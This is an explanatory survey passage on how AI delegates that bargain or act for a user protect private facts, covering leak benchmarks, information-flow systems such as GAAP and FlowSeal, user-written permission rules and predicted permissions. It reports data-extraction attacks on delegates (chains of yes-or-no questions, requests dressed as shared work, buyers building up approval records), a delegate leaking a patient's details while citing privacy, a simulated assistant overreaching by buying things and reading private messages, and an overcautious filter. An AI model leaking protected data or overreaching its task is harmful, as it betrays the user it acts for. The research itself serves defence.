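On average, models withheld 89.7 percent of protected facts when the counterpart asked for everything at once, but only 66.1 percent when it asked a series of yes-or-no questions. The strongest models were almost unaffected by the style of questioning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that each yes-or-no question looks harmless, but the answers together reveal the protected fact. Victor's questions about $8,500 and then $9,500 would work the same way. The type of policy mattered little. Average scores ranged from 78.7 percent for coarser versions to 82.6 percent for conditions, so adding a condition to a rule did not make models worse at following it.

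Even a score of 99 percent leaves some risk for someone who talks to many buyers. Dana has four facts to protect. If each leaked independently at DeepSeek-V3.1's average rate, the chance of at least one leak across 20 buyers would be nearly 50 percent. At GPT-5.4's rate, it would be about 11 percent. Leaks probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures.

On the other hand, the true leak rates may be higher, because the scoring checks for the protected facts in roughly their original wording and can miss a paraphrase. In one reprinted conversation, the protected facts include a customer's address in Geneva and his five contacts with support in a month. The delegate mentions Switzerland and "multiple times this month", and gets a perfect privacy score. The policy may have allowed those vaguer versions, but the scoring method can't determine whether it did. A delegate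 that told Victor "a bit over nine" might also pass by the same method.

In another reprinted conversation, a model restates its policy while breaking it. The delegate declines to share a patient's details on privacy grounds, but in the same reply it gives the patient's hospital number and date of birth and adds that nobody should share them publicly without consent.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Zheng and colleagues added PrivacyChecker, which has a model examine where information is going, to three of the weaker models. The share of protected facts withheld rose from 48.3 to 75.8 percent for Ministral-3-3B and from 57.8 to 63.7 percent for Apertus-70B, with little change in usefulness. Both still withheld far less than the strongest models did without a checker.

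### Following the data with fixed code

Fixed code can apply a disclosure rule without interpreting the conversation if it tracks where each piece of data came from. Information flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label onto anything made from it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a version in which the label lists the permitted readers. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, anything made from *x* and *y* may go only to people in both *R*(*x*) and *R*(*y*). For example, because Dana's garage invoice contains both the service history and her address, the code would withhold it from a buyer who may see the history but not the address.

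*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called GAAP. Each rule allows or denies the disclosure of one data item to one outside party. If Dana used GAAP, her address would be kept in a private store, and the delegate would see only the name "home address". To send the address to Victor, the delegate would write a short program that looks it up and emails it to him. GAAP would run the program itself, label the address as it left the store, and check for a rule about that item and that recipient before anything was sent. If there were no rule, GAAP would ask Dana and save her answer, unless she allowed the disclosure "just once".

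GAAP also logs past disclosures, because disclosed data can come back in a reply. Suppose Victor's reply quotes the address, and the delegate later goes to forward that reply to another buyer. The log shows that Victor received the address, so GAAP labels his reply as something that may contain it and checks again. GAAP also treats the company that runs the model as an outside party, so Dana can keep the address from the model itself.

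Stanley and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on each of 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked every one. When a second model acted as judge instead, five of the seven succeeded on at least some tasks. But GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than an unprotected agent, and did about 10 percent worse on a separate test with less predictable tasks. Across two larger sets of tasks, it raised running costs from $28.25 to $80.78 and the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds.

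With GAAP, the user got an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 when the system didn't save the answers. Of the 100 tasks, 80 were variations on the other 20, so saved answers were unusually likely to apply again. Someone whose delegate meets a new buyer every day would benefit less, because each buyer is a new outside party.

Several of Dana's rules wouldn't fit GAAP. Its rules can't depend on the stage of the deal, so she would have to change the permission for her address by hand after agreeing a price. She could handle "coarser" by storing "part of town" as a separate item. GAAP also depends on accurate descriptions of who receives data from each tool, and it doesn't protect anything the user types into the prompt. If Dana tells her delegate in chat that she would take $9,000, GAAP has no label for that figure.

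Dana's reservation price would be a problem even in the private store. To bargain, the delegate has to compare Victor's offer with her $9,000 floor. GAAP labels whatever follows from a comparison with private data, because the next step can reveal the result. This is sound, because offers do reveal something about the floor, but it means that the message "I can do $9,600" carries the floor's label, and rule 2 would block it. If Dana allowed the floor to go to Victor so that bargaining could continue, the delegate could also tell him the $9,000 figure itself. The tests covered areas such as banking, travel and shopping, where a private fact usually either goes to the recipient or doesn't.

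Letting labelled data out is called declassification. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let their agent ask for blanket declassification because, they argue, whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Their system instead asks the user to approve individual actions, which in a negotiation could mean having to approve every counter-offer.

### Combining a model with code

A model that reads the conversation can tell a counter-offer from a confession, but the counterpart can influence it. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested a delegate whose instructions contained a strict consent procedure. When it received a request for information, it had to check who was asking and get the data owner's permission. Earlier attempts to extract data obtained 1.9 to 3.0 percent of the protected items. New attempts that presented the exchange as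 ordinary shared work obtained 43.8 to 75.6 percent, because the delegate often didn't recognise them as requests for information and so didn't start the procedure. The models in these tests were weaker than the best available in late 2026, which may be harder to mislead.

The researchers' own system, FlowSeal, combines both kinds of enforcement. Fixed code intercepts every outgoing message, letting through those to trusted recipients and blocking those to banned ones. For anyone else, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and outputs only "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so a counterpart can't send it arguments directly. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of protected items.

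Removing parts of the system showed that the code that intercepts messages ensures a check takes place, and the separate model makes the check selective enough to be useful. On one of the attacks, the full system leaked 0.5 percent and completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks. Without the code, leakage rose to 28.4 percent. With the code but no separate model, the researchers had to choose a fixed answer for unknown recipients. Letting everything through leaked 24.9 percent, while blocking everything leaked 1.3 percent but completed no ordinary tasks.

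FlowSeal added less than two cents to each run and made runs take 37 percent longer. Its larger drawback was excessive caution. When the data owner was willing to consent to a legitimate request, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7 percent of the requested items, compared with at least 61 percent for the instruction-based defences in the same test. Its delegate also asked for consent less often. The separate model missed some paraphrases and blocked some harmless messages that only mentioned a protected record. It is instructed to block anything derived from a protected record, so if Dana's floor were on the list, it would have to decide whether "$9,600" counts as derived from it.

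The remaining enforcer is Dana herself. She must still decide each case that an ask rule covers, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out, but code can reduce the number of cases. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents by how many actions needed a person's approval because the code couldn't show that they complied with the policy. Basic tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the number of completed tasks. PRUDENTIA, whose agent knows the rules and plans around them, reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier tracking system.

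These results suggest enforcing the rules for different facts in different ways. Dana's medical reason can be withheld from the delegate entirely. Code suits the address, which is fixed text that should go only to particular people. Protecting the floor requires a model to judge the wording of messages, but if the delegate has to enter each offered price in a separate field, a few lines of code can enforce Dana's limits on price cuts.

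## The work of writing rules, and whether written rules protect

Fixed code can keep Dana's address from everyone except a verified buyer, but only if she has written a rule about it. Stating, checking and updating such rules is her specification burden. It grows quickly with the number of cases the rules cover.

### Counting the decisions

The most thorough policy would give a separate answer for every fact, every kind of recipient and every stage of a deal. Suppose Dana's delegate holds 25 facts about her and deals with six kinds of recipient: verified private buyers, unverified ones, dealers, the listing site, a transport firm and her insurer. A deal has three stages: bargaining, an agreed price and viewing time, and a paid deposit. Her policy is then a table with

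25 × 6 × 3 = 450 cells.

At ten seconds per cell, she needs 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes, to fill it in. Because the three numbers multiply, some additions take much longer than others. Adding one fact means 18 more cells and three more minutes, adding another kind of recipient means 75 cells and twelve and a half minutes, and adding a fourth stage means 150 cells and 25 minutes.

Rereading the table at five seconds per cell would take about another 37 minutes. If Dana later sells her furniture and a tenth of the answers need to change, she can correct those 45 cells in under eight minutes, but she may have to read all 450 to find them. Few of the systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed would clearly let her make these changes.

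Hardly anyone would fill in such a table. Dana's own policy has only nine rules, because words like "anyone" and "always" cover many cells. Her rule about the lowest acceptable price settles all 18 cells for that fact in one line. But her rules mention only six facts. Even if they settled all 108 cells for those six, her default would send the other 342, or 76 percent, back to her as approval requests. This is sensible if most of those cases never come up, but if they do, she has only postponed the work.

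### What grouping loses

Dana could shrink the table by sorting her 25 facts into five groups, such as prices, home and health, and her six kinds of recipient into buyers and everyone else. With three stages, this leaves 30 cells, which take five minutes to fill in. Each answer then covers 15 of the original cells, some of which need different answers. The "prices" group, for instance, contains the asking price, which everyone should know, and the lowest price she would accept, which she should keep secret.

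A count of wrong answers can understate the damage. Suppose the right answer is "tell" in three of the 18 cells for Dana's address: for a verified buyer after an agreement or after a deposit, and for the transport firm after a deposit. In the other 15, the delegate should name only the part of town. If Dana's rule is to give the part of town in every case, the delegate is right 15 times out of 18, but nobody can collect the car. If she adds one exception for verified buyers who have agreed on a price and a time, it is right 17 times out of 18. The exception corrects two of the three errors because it mentions both things the answer depends on, who is asking and how far the deal has gone.

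Kelley, Benisch and colleagues (2010), in *When Are Users Comfortable Sharing Locations with Advertisers?*, measured this kind of loss. They tracked the phones of 27 people from a university community for three weeks. Each day they asked the participants when they would have been comfortable letting advertisers see where they were. From more than 7,500 hours of answers, the researchers calculated the best policy each person could have had with various kinds of setting. In simplified form, they scored a policy as

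hours rightly shared − *c* × hours wrongly shared,

where *c* is how much worse it is to reveal a private hour than to miss a chance to share. Consider someone who would share the 40 hours of a working week but not the other 128. With a single on/off switch, "on" scores 40 − 128*c*, which is negative even when *c* is 1. The best choice is therefore "off", which gives up all 40 hours. One rule for weekdays from nine to five recovers them without a mistake.

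The participants' answers showed the same pattern. Once *c* reached about 15, rules that combined place, time and day of the week allowed nearly three times as much sharing as the switch. At a *c* of 100, a single rule of this kind was enough for almost the same gain. This suggests Dana doesn't need hundreds of cells, provided her few rules can refer to the right conditions. However, Kelley and colleagues used a computer to find the best rules from three weeks of each person's answers, while Dana has to think of hers before the first buyer writes to her.

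### Rules that people wrote about their location

People who write their own rules tend to leave out conditions that matter to them. In *My Privacy Policy*, Patil, Le Gall and colleagues (2012) asked 103 adults in the United States to say in everyday language who could see their location and when. Fifteen wrote no usable rule, and 70 of the other 88 wrote three or fewer. The respondents also rated seven considerations from 1 to 5. How often someone looks up their location averaged 4.1, but only 2 of the 234 usable rules mentioned it. The level of detail averaged 4.2 and appeared in 12 rules. Three-quarters of the rules referred to a recipient, and no other consideration appeared in more than a fifth.

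Some rules also left the hardest judgement to the software. Twenty-six, for example, dealt with emergencies, but a program cannot easily decide what counts as one. When the researchers offered everyone a chance to revise, only five people took it. Nobody's location was at risk, and the only reward was a place in a draw for $15, so the respondents may not have tried very hard. Someone setting up a delegate to sell a car has more at stake, but may be just as eager to finish.

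A later experiment compared people's rules with their wishes in particular cases. Patil, Schlegel and colleagues (2014), in *Reflection or Action?*, had 35 people each name 16 contacts, divided into family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances. The participants chose the days and hours when each group could see their location, and the rules denied requests at all other times. For the next 15 days, an app showed them simulated requests from these contacts. Nearly 65 percent of the 2,034 responses differed from the person's own rules. The rules were too strict in about half of these cases and too loose in the rest.

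These totals combine two groups that behaved very differently. The app told 19 participants what their rules had just done and asked whether they agreed. It asked the other 16 to decide for themselves, without reminding them of their rules.

| Group | Rule too strict | Rule too loose | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told what the rule had done | 32% | 51% | 83% |
| Asked to decide | 33% | 10% | 43% |

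The second group gives the better measure of how well a rule predicts a decision. There, the rules were wrong 43 percent of the time, and about three-quarters of the errors came from rules that were too strict. Patil and colleagues suspect that people chose cautious settings at the start. The 83 percent in the first group is worse than chance, so poor rules can't fully explain it. The researchers were unsure why immediate notice of a disclosure provoked so many objections, but warn that people may react badly to being told of something they can no longer stop.

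This makes it harder to say what the participants really wanted. The researchers assigned them to the two groups at random, yet one group objected to sharing in 51 percent of cases, while the other refused in only 10 percent. No rule can match a preference that depends so heavily on how the question is asked. The study also had narrower limits, since the requests were hypothetical, many participants were students, and participants could neither change their rules nor make them depend on location. Location was one of the conditions that helped most in the advertising study.

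Revising rules helps only up to a point. *My Privacy Policy* describes earlier work by Sadeh and colleagues (2009) on PeopleFinder, a location-sharing system. Its users were often dissatisfied with what their rules disclosed, even after revising them. *Reflection or Action?* reports that the benefit of feedback in that system levelled off after a while.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

All of this work predates AI agents and concerns a single fact. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Ting Yan tested whether written rules help people control an agent that acts for them. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, calendar tasks and trip preparations.

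The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assistant's task. For example, it tried to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the person's private messages.

The participants supervised the assistant in one of three ways. One group of 34 allowed or refused each action themselves. For another group of 44, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The remaining 35 first set four rules of their own, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

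| | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more overreach actions per person went through. They blocked 14.5 points less than model review did (interval 3.2 to 25.8). The necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. Participants also felt about equally in control in all three, so the rule-writers did not sense that their protection was weaker.

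The rules rarely let overreach through by themselves. Of the 245 overreach actions the rule-writers faced, "automatically" rules let 15 run, "never" rules stopped 31, and "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the rule-writers, who approved 133. So the rule-writers explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Nearly all of the weaker protection came from how people answered when the assistant asked for approval. If the rule-writers had approved requests at the same rate as the people who decided everything, about 95 of the 245 actions (39 percent) would have run, almost the same as the 40 percent in the other group. Taken together, the firm rules made little difference in either direction.

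The rules also cut approval requests only modestly, from 18.0 to 10.9, and most of this reduction did not depend on what the participants had written. The simulation automatically ran five actions that belonged to none of the four categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport. The participants' own choices removed only about two more requests each.

Total time fell by 12.9 seconds after adjustment, but the confidence interval runs from a 46.3-second decrease to a 20.6-second increase. The rule-writers spent about 98 seconds each on approvals, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing four rules. That is about eight seconds per rule, close to the ten assumed for Dana's table. Since people write the rules only once, Yan expects the savings to grow with use. On these averages, a second identical day would take about 45 seconds less with rules than without, but the experiment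 covered only one day.

### Preferring a rule and committing to one

The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10, although they could have settled most decisions in advance. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four of their rules.

They had a good reason to do so, because the categories were broad. A rule about spending covered both the ride to the airport and the lounge pass, so either firm answer would have been wrong for one of them. Few people chose "never", and outside the private-information category their six "never" rules stopped 11 necessary actions as well as 11 overreach actions.

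In the private information category, by contrast, both actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Even so, 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Those who chose "ask" didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and may have wanted to allow for a case they hadn't thought of.

Some rule-writers chose "ask" even when their views seemed firm. Before the simulated day, every participant had answered two example questions for each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer gave the same firm answer to both, either "automatically" twice or "never" twice. Rule-writers wrote the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in 10 of the others. Yan describes this as a gap between preference, which is a view about how a case should go, and commitment, which lets that view decide cases the person hasn't seen yet.

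Dana may feel certain that no buyer should hear about her medical treatment, and still choose "ask" in case a situation arises where it would help. She would then have to be just as certain each time she was asked, perhaps with Victor waiting for a reply. Under "ask" rules, participants received 56 requests to approve overreach actions for which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, since a concrete request contains details that a general question lacks. But an "ask" rule doesn't protect them from a change of mind they would later regret.

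Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", software should show them examples of what it would ask them about and how often. It could also offer narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a familiar recipient but asks about new ones, or a single exception that leaves the general rule in place. For Dana, the private-information category is the most useful comparison. The buyer doesn't need to know her lowest price or her medical reason at any stage of the sale, so she loses little by setting a firm "never". Her address is closer to the spending category because the delegate must eventually give it to somebody, so she needs a rule with conditions for it.

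### How much weight the experiment can bear

The session took about 11 minutes, and the participants had nothing to lose because the money, messages and bank account were imaginary. People might read a request more carefully if it concerned their own savings, or less carefully after a month of similar requests.

Recruitment was only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan added people to the rule-writing group alone, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups. These additions don't explain the result. Among the 94 people who remained from the first 100, rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved each action, a slightly larger gap than in the full sample.

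The uneven group sizes in that first sample (34, 44 and 16) are another reason for doubt. If each of the 94 people had an equal chance of joining each group, a split this uneven would occur by luck about once in 600 tries. Either the chances were unequal, or more people left the study or failed its checks in the group that had to write rules. If many people gave up at the rules page, those who stayed may have been more agreeable than average and more inclined to approve things.

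The difference from model review is less certain than the difference from approving each action. Running several tests raises the chance that at least one succeeds by luck, so researchers correct for the number of tests. After a correction for six tests, the difference from approving each action remained clear (*p* = 0.009), but the difference from model review narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (*p* = 0.068). The results did not support either of the predictions Yan had registered before collecting the data, which were that rules would save time and would match people's earlier preferences better than model review did.

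"Overreach" can also be harmless. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which between 84 and 100 percent of each group approved when asked. Many people may have been glad of it. But leaving out the call slightly widens the gap in approval rates between the rule-writers and those who approved each action, from about 26 points to 28, so this one harmless item doesn't account for the result.

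The experiment differs from Dana's situation most in what the assistant did. Only one of the seven actions, a public post announcing that the user was travelling, clearly told other people something private. Reading bank transactions or messages exposes them to the assistant, but not to a counterpart. Participants were warier of the post than of any other overreach action, yet the rule-writers approved it in 48 percent of the cases where they were asked, compared with 21 percent among people who were asked to approve each action. Nobody in the experiment was bargaining against the user, and no request came from someone who stood to gain from the answer.

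### Why the rule-writers approved more

Everyone saw the same description of each overreach action, so the wording can't explain why the rule-writers approved 67 percent of the requests and the people who decided everything approved 40 percent. Part of the gap may exist because people who wrote "never" for private information weren't shown the request to read their messages, so the firmest refusals weren't counted. But even if the rule-writers would have refused all 46 overreach actions that their firm rules settled, their approval rate would have been 133 out of 245, or 54 percent, which is still well above 40.

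The number of requests explains little of the difference in approval rates. Rule-writers and people under model review got almost the same number of requests, but their approval rates were 21 percentage points apart. Approval fatigue doesn't explain the difference either, at least in so short a session, because the people who got the most requests approved the smallest share.

The apparent meaning of a request may have mattered more. The instructions told the model-review group that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about, so each request carried a mild warning. An "ask" rule sends back both necessary and unnecessary actions, so its requests carry no such warning. This could explain a difference between the rule-writers and the model-review group, but not between the rule-writers and the people who approved each action, whose requests carried no warning either.

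Writing the rules may itself have reassured people. They could have taken each request as a sign that their safeguard was working, and looked at the request less closely. Alternatively, thinking about deletion and spending in general may have made a $12 insurance policy look trivial. In the location experiment by Patil and colleagues, people who decided for themselves refused to share far less often than others objected after the fact, which supports the broader idea that feeling in control makes people more willing to share. But everyone in Yan's experiment made their own decisions, so control in the moment doesn't explain why the groups differed.

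A new experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone a trial day on which the assistant asks about every action. One group would write rules beforehand, another would receive a ready-made set, and a third would have none. Because everyone would see every request, no refusals would be missing from the count. If only the first group approved more requests, the cause would be writing the rules. If the first two groups did, the cause would be having rules. If all three approved at the same rate, the original gap probably came from differences between participants, missing refusals, or chance. The researchers could also add "you asked to decide this yourself" to a random half of the requests to test whether a reminder of the rule makes people less careful. They would need to record how many people quit while writing rules.

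### Sorting an agent's actions into categories

Yan decided before the experiment which category each action belonged to. A real product would need software to do this, and the same paper tests a prototype. For each tool it offers, an outside service gives the agent the tool's name, a short description and a list of inputs. A language model uses this information to label the tool by what it does, what sensitive data it handles and whether it affects anyone besides the user. The user's rules then apply to these labels. As in Dana's policy, the strictest matching rule applies, and the default is "ask".

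Three people labelled 120 tools by hand, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones, as a standard for comparison. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model. It identified the main action correctly for 90 percent of the test tools, but got the complete set of action labels right for only 69 percent.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier missed 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and blocked 4 percent that it should have left alone. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. Asking the user didn't help more because the model's wrong answers usually had high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence level at which the software asks.

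The labels also sometimes changed between runs. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. A "never" rule for a difficult tool might therefore work or fail depending on which run's label the software had stored. The test covered only tools with ordinary descriptions, not the misleading ones a dishonest developer could write. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security barrier on its own.

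The participants in the experiment did not encounter these errors, so a product built this way could protect people less well than the results suggest. Even a perfect classifier would not be enough for Dana, because it labels tools rather than individual messages. Her delegate uses the same email tool to tell Victor that the car is still available and to send him her address. A "never" rule for that tool would block both messages and end the sale, an "automatically" rule would allow both, and an "ask" rule would require her approval for every message.

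## Rules predicted from a person's earlier choices

Every time Dana answers an approval request, she reveals something about what she is willing to disclose. Software could collect her answers, infer rules from them, and ask her only when it isn't sure. She wouldn't have to write any rules, and she would get fewer requests as the record grew.

Few existing systems learn from a user's earlier decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that does. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, five predict a policy from the user's request or other context, without asking for any preferences.

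### Three answers and a fourth request

Suppose Dana has written no rules and has answered three requests so far.

| Who asked | For what | Stage | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor, a private buyer | Home address | Price and viewing time agreed | Allow |
| A dealer | Home address | No offer yet | Refuse |
| A transport firm | Phone number | Preparing a quote | Allow |

Nadia, another private buyer, now asks for the address. She has agreed on a price but hasn't fixed a time to see the car.

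After collecting the answers, the software has to generalise from them. At least three rules fit Dana's answers about her address: the software may give it to private buyers, to anyone who has agreed on a price, or to anyone who has agreed on both a price and a time. Nadia would get the address under the first two rules but not the third.

If the software then gives the three rules equal weight, it is 67 percent confident that Dana would say yes. With a threshold of 90 percent, that is too low to act on, so it asks her. If she refuses, only the last rule still fits her choices, and the software can refuse the next buyer in Nadia's position without asking. If she agrees, it still can't determine whether a dealer who has agreed on a price may have the address.

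In practice, a predictor is usually a model that takes the person's past decisions as input and gives an answer with a confidence score, without listing candidate rules like this. The threshold still works the same way, and raising it means fewer mistakes but more questions for the person.

### Predicting from a person's own answers and other people's

Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine that they were training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as booking travel or filing taxes. For each item of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or withhold it always. Both "this time" options also told the assistant to ask again next time. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

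The resulting predictor has two parts. One finds people with similar answers and recommends what they chose, much as an online shop recommends products. The other is a language model that reads the person's own past decisions, the most reliable of those recommendations, and facts about the person such as their age and attitude to privacy. Accuracy depended on how much information the predictor had about the person.

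| Past questions available | Accuracy | Items people wanted withheld that it would share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

With the full history and a high confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the predictor decided only 25.9 percent of requests, so the person would still have to answer the rest.

These figures also exclude the more than half of answers in which participants asked the assistant to check with them again. Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, about 34 and 11 percent of the total. The results therefore show how well software can predict settled views, but an assistant in daily use would also encounter unsettled ones.

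### Deciding only what an earlier answer implies

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test. Its system, ARIEL, decides a request only if an earlier answer implies the result. For example, someone who let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account would presumably let the same bank have part of it for the same purpose.

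ARIEL describes each request by the data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or condition. A language model first ranks data from least to most sensitive, recipients from most to least trusted, and purposes from best to least protected. It bases these rankings on the user's past answers where it can, and on general social norms elsewhere.

When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one respect. The model places the differing values on the relevant ladder, and fixed rules compare them:

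- If the person allowed the past request, and the new value is on the same rung or a lower one, ARIEL allows the new request.
- If the person refused the past request, and the new value is on the same rung or a higher one, ARIEL refuses the new request.

If several past answers apply and disagree, the majority wins. If none applies, or the vote is tied, ARIEL asks the person.

If the software records Nadia and Victor simply as private buyers, their requests differ only in the stage of the deal. But Nadia hasn't fixed a time, so her request has less protection and Dana's approval for Victor doesn't carry over. ARIEL ignores the dealer's request because it differs from Nadia's in both recipient and stage. ARIEL therefore asks Dana. If Nadia had fixed a time and wanted only the street name, ARIEL would have applied Dana's approval for Victor without asking her.

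Flemings and colleagues compared ARIEL with the simpler method of showing a model the person's past answers and letting it decide or abstain. They used two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records, with 60 past answers per person. The scores below are for GPT-5 and measure how well each method identified the requests people would allow. Wrongful sharing and wrongful withholding both lower the score, and 100 is perfect.

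| Method | Student records: score | Requests decided | Smart home: score | Requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees past answers and may abstain | 74.4 | 2,961 of 3,020 | 80.0 | 4,921 of 5,000 |
| ARIEL | 84.8 | 1,603 of 3,020 | 87.4 | 3,810 of 5,000 |
| Model sees past answers, scored only on the requests ARIEL decided | 82.0 | 1,603 | 85.7 | 3,810 |

On student records, ARIEL reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by 40.6 percent. Most of this gain came from choosing which requests to answer, since the plain model did almost as well on the requests that ARIEL decided (last row). ARIEL's main strength is detecting when the past answers are not enough, which the plain model did poorly even when it could abstain. As a result, the person still had to decide 47 percent of the student-record requests.

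The ladders could cause problems for Dana. One that Gemini 2.5 Pro built for a survey participant puts information about the home and its security on the third of six rungs, and sensitive location data on the fifth. If Dana's address were on the fifth rung, approving its disclosure to Victor would also let the delegate tell him about her burglar alarm when he asked for the same purpose. Her $9,000 floor has no obvious place on such a ladder, because revealing it is dangerous only when the recipient is bargaining with her. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that the order can depend on the recipient. A person might hide their income from a parent more carefully than their Social Security number, and do the reverse with a friend.

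Majority voting is also risky for secrets, because two loosely related approvals can outvote one refusal. Flemings and colleagues mention a variant that asks the person whenever past answers conflict, which would suit Dana better.

### Learning from a crowd

Neither method has much data on Dana's first day, so a delegate could start with other people's judgments instead. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected such judgments from 599 online annotators in more than 20 countries, all fluent in English. The annotators read invented scenarios, each with two messages that an agent might send. They marked whether each message leaked something private or left out something the task needed, chose the better message and explained why.

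The researchers then trained three small models on this material. During training, a judge model compared each small model's new messages, using what the annotators had written about the same scenario as a reference. The best of the three, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, leaked in 56.1 percent of test scenarios before training and 28.6 percent after. Its omissions fell slightly, from 53.4 to 51.2 percent, and the share of its messages with neither fault rose from 19.1 to 32.6 percent. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, produced messages with neither fault 63.2 percent of the time without this training. The researchers deliberately made the scenarios hard by keeping only those in which an agent had leaked.

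The annotators' reasons were important. The researchers also trained a judge to predict the annotators' labels and preferences without access to their explanations of each scenario. With this judge, Nemotron leaked about as rarely (27.8 percent), but its omissions rose to 62.4 percent, apparently because it had learned to protect privacy by saying less.

A crowd's judgment can still differ from Dana's. Two annotators agreed only 78.4 percent of the time on whether a message leaked information, and Tamber and colleagues accept that their training can't exactly match any one person's preferences. In Flemings and colleagues' tests on the smart-home survey, GPT-5 scored 58.4 on sharing when given what people in general found acceptable, and 79.0 when given the person's own answers instead. These results suggest that shared norms may be a reasonable starting point, but that a person's own answers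 are a much better guide to what they would share.

### Four assumptions behind prediction

The case for letting a prediction decide in Dana's place rests on four premises:

1. Her past answers express what she wants, and not haste or confusion.
2. She will still want the same things later.
3. The new case resembles the old ones in the ways that mattered to her.
4. A wrong prediction costs little compared with the questions that prediction saves.

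There is good reason to doubt that people's earlier choices are a reliable guide. When participants in Wu and colleagues' study wrongly believed that a task needed some item of data, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time. A predictor trained on these answers would repeat the mistake and still be rated accurate, because accuracy here means agreement with what people chose. Answers given late in a long run of requests may also reflect tiredness. But participants were more careful with the most sensitive data, withholding Social Security numbers in 46 percent of cases where the task needed them. The record may therefore be most reliable for the facts that people care about most, although it will contain fewer examples of them.

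The evidence for stable preferences comes from single sittings. Many of Wu and colleagues' participants were consistent across subjects, but the study took only about 18 minutes. Flemings and colleagues also relied on one-time questionnaires, and ARIEL can't detect a change of mind. Dana's preferences are likely to change within a month. She may keep her moving date private in May, then decide in late June that a quick sale is worth revealing it. She could also suddenly change her mind about sharing her address if a stranger turned up unannounced.

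It is difficult to judge whether a new case resembles an earlier one. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 errors by a model that reasoned directly from past answers, and 14 came from treating different things as alike. In one, the model inferred that a person would share contacts with housemates because the person had shared them with parents and close friends. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, give the example of a stranger who asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion, when only the user can tell whether the stranger is a relative.

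Janus is a platform for testing ways to involve users in permission decisions. Brigham and colleagues used it to test six designs in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that the simulations showed a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. No design was best in every setting. Because the users were simulated, the test shows how a poorly fitting rule can arise, but not how often this would happen with real people.

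A person may want different limits on what is shared in response to the same request when an AI handles it. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), a study of 169 people, found that the limits they set on sharing private information varied with whether an AI was doing the sharing. Dana's own old messages to buyers may therefore be a poor guide to what she wants from her delegate.

A counterpart can also exploit the agent's reliance on similar past choices. A buyer might ask several harmless questions first to build up a record of approvals, or describe a request for the moving date as part of arranging the viewing. Flemings and colleagues assume that nobody designs requests to manipulate the agent, and leave other parts of the system to handle such attacks. An identity check wouldn't stop this buyer, because he may be who he says he is.

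### When a wrong guess is expensive

The fourth premise is reasonable for actions that Dana can undo. Since she can't undo a disclosure, the delegate needs to be much surer before it makes one.

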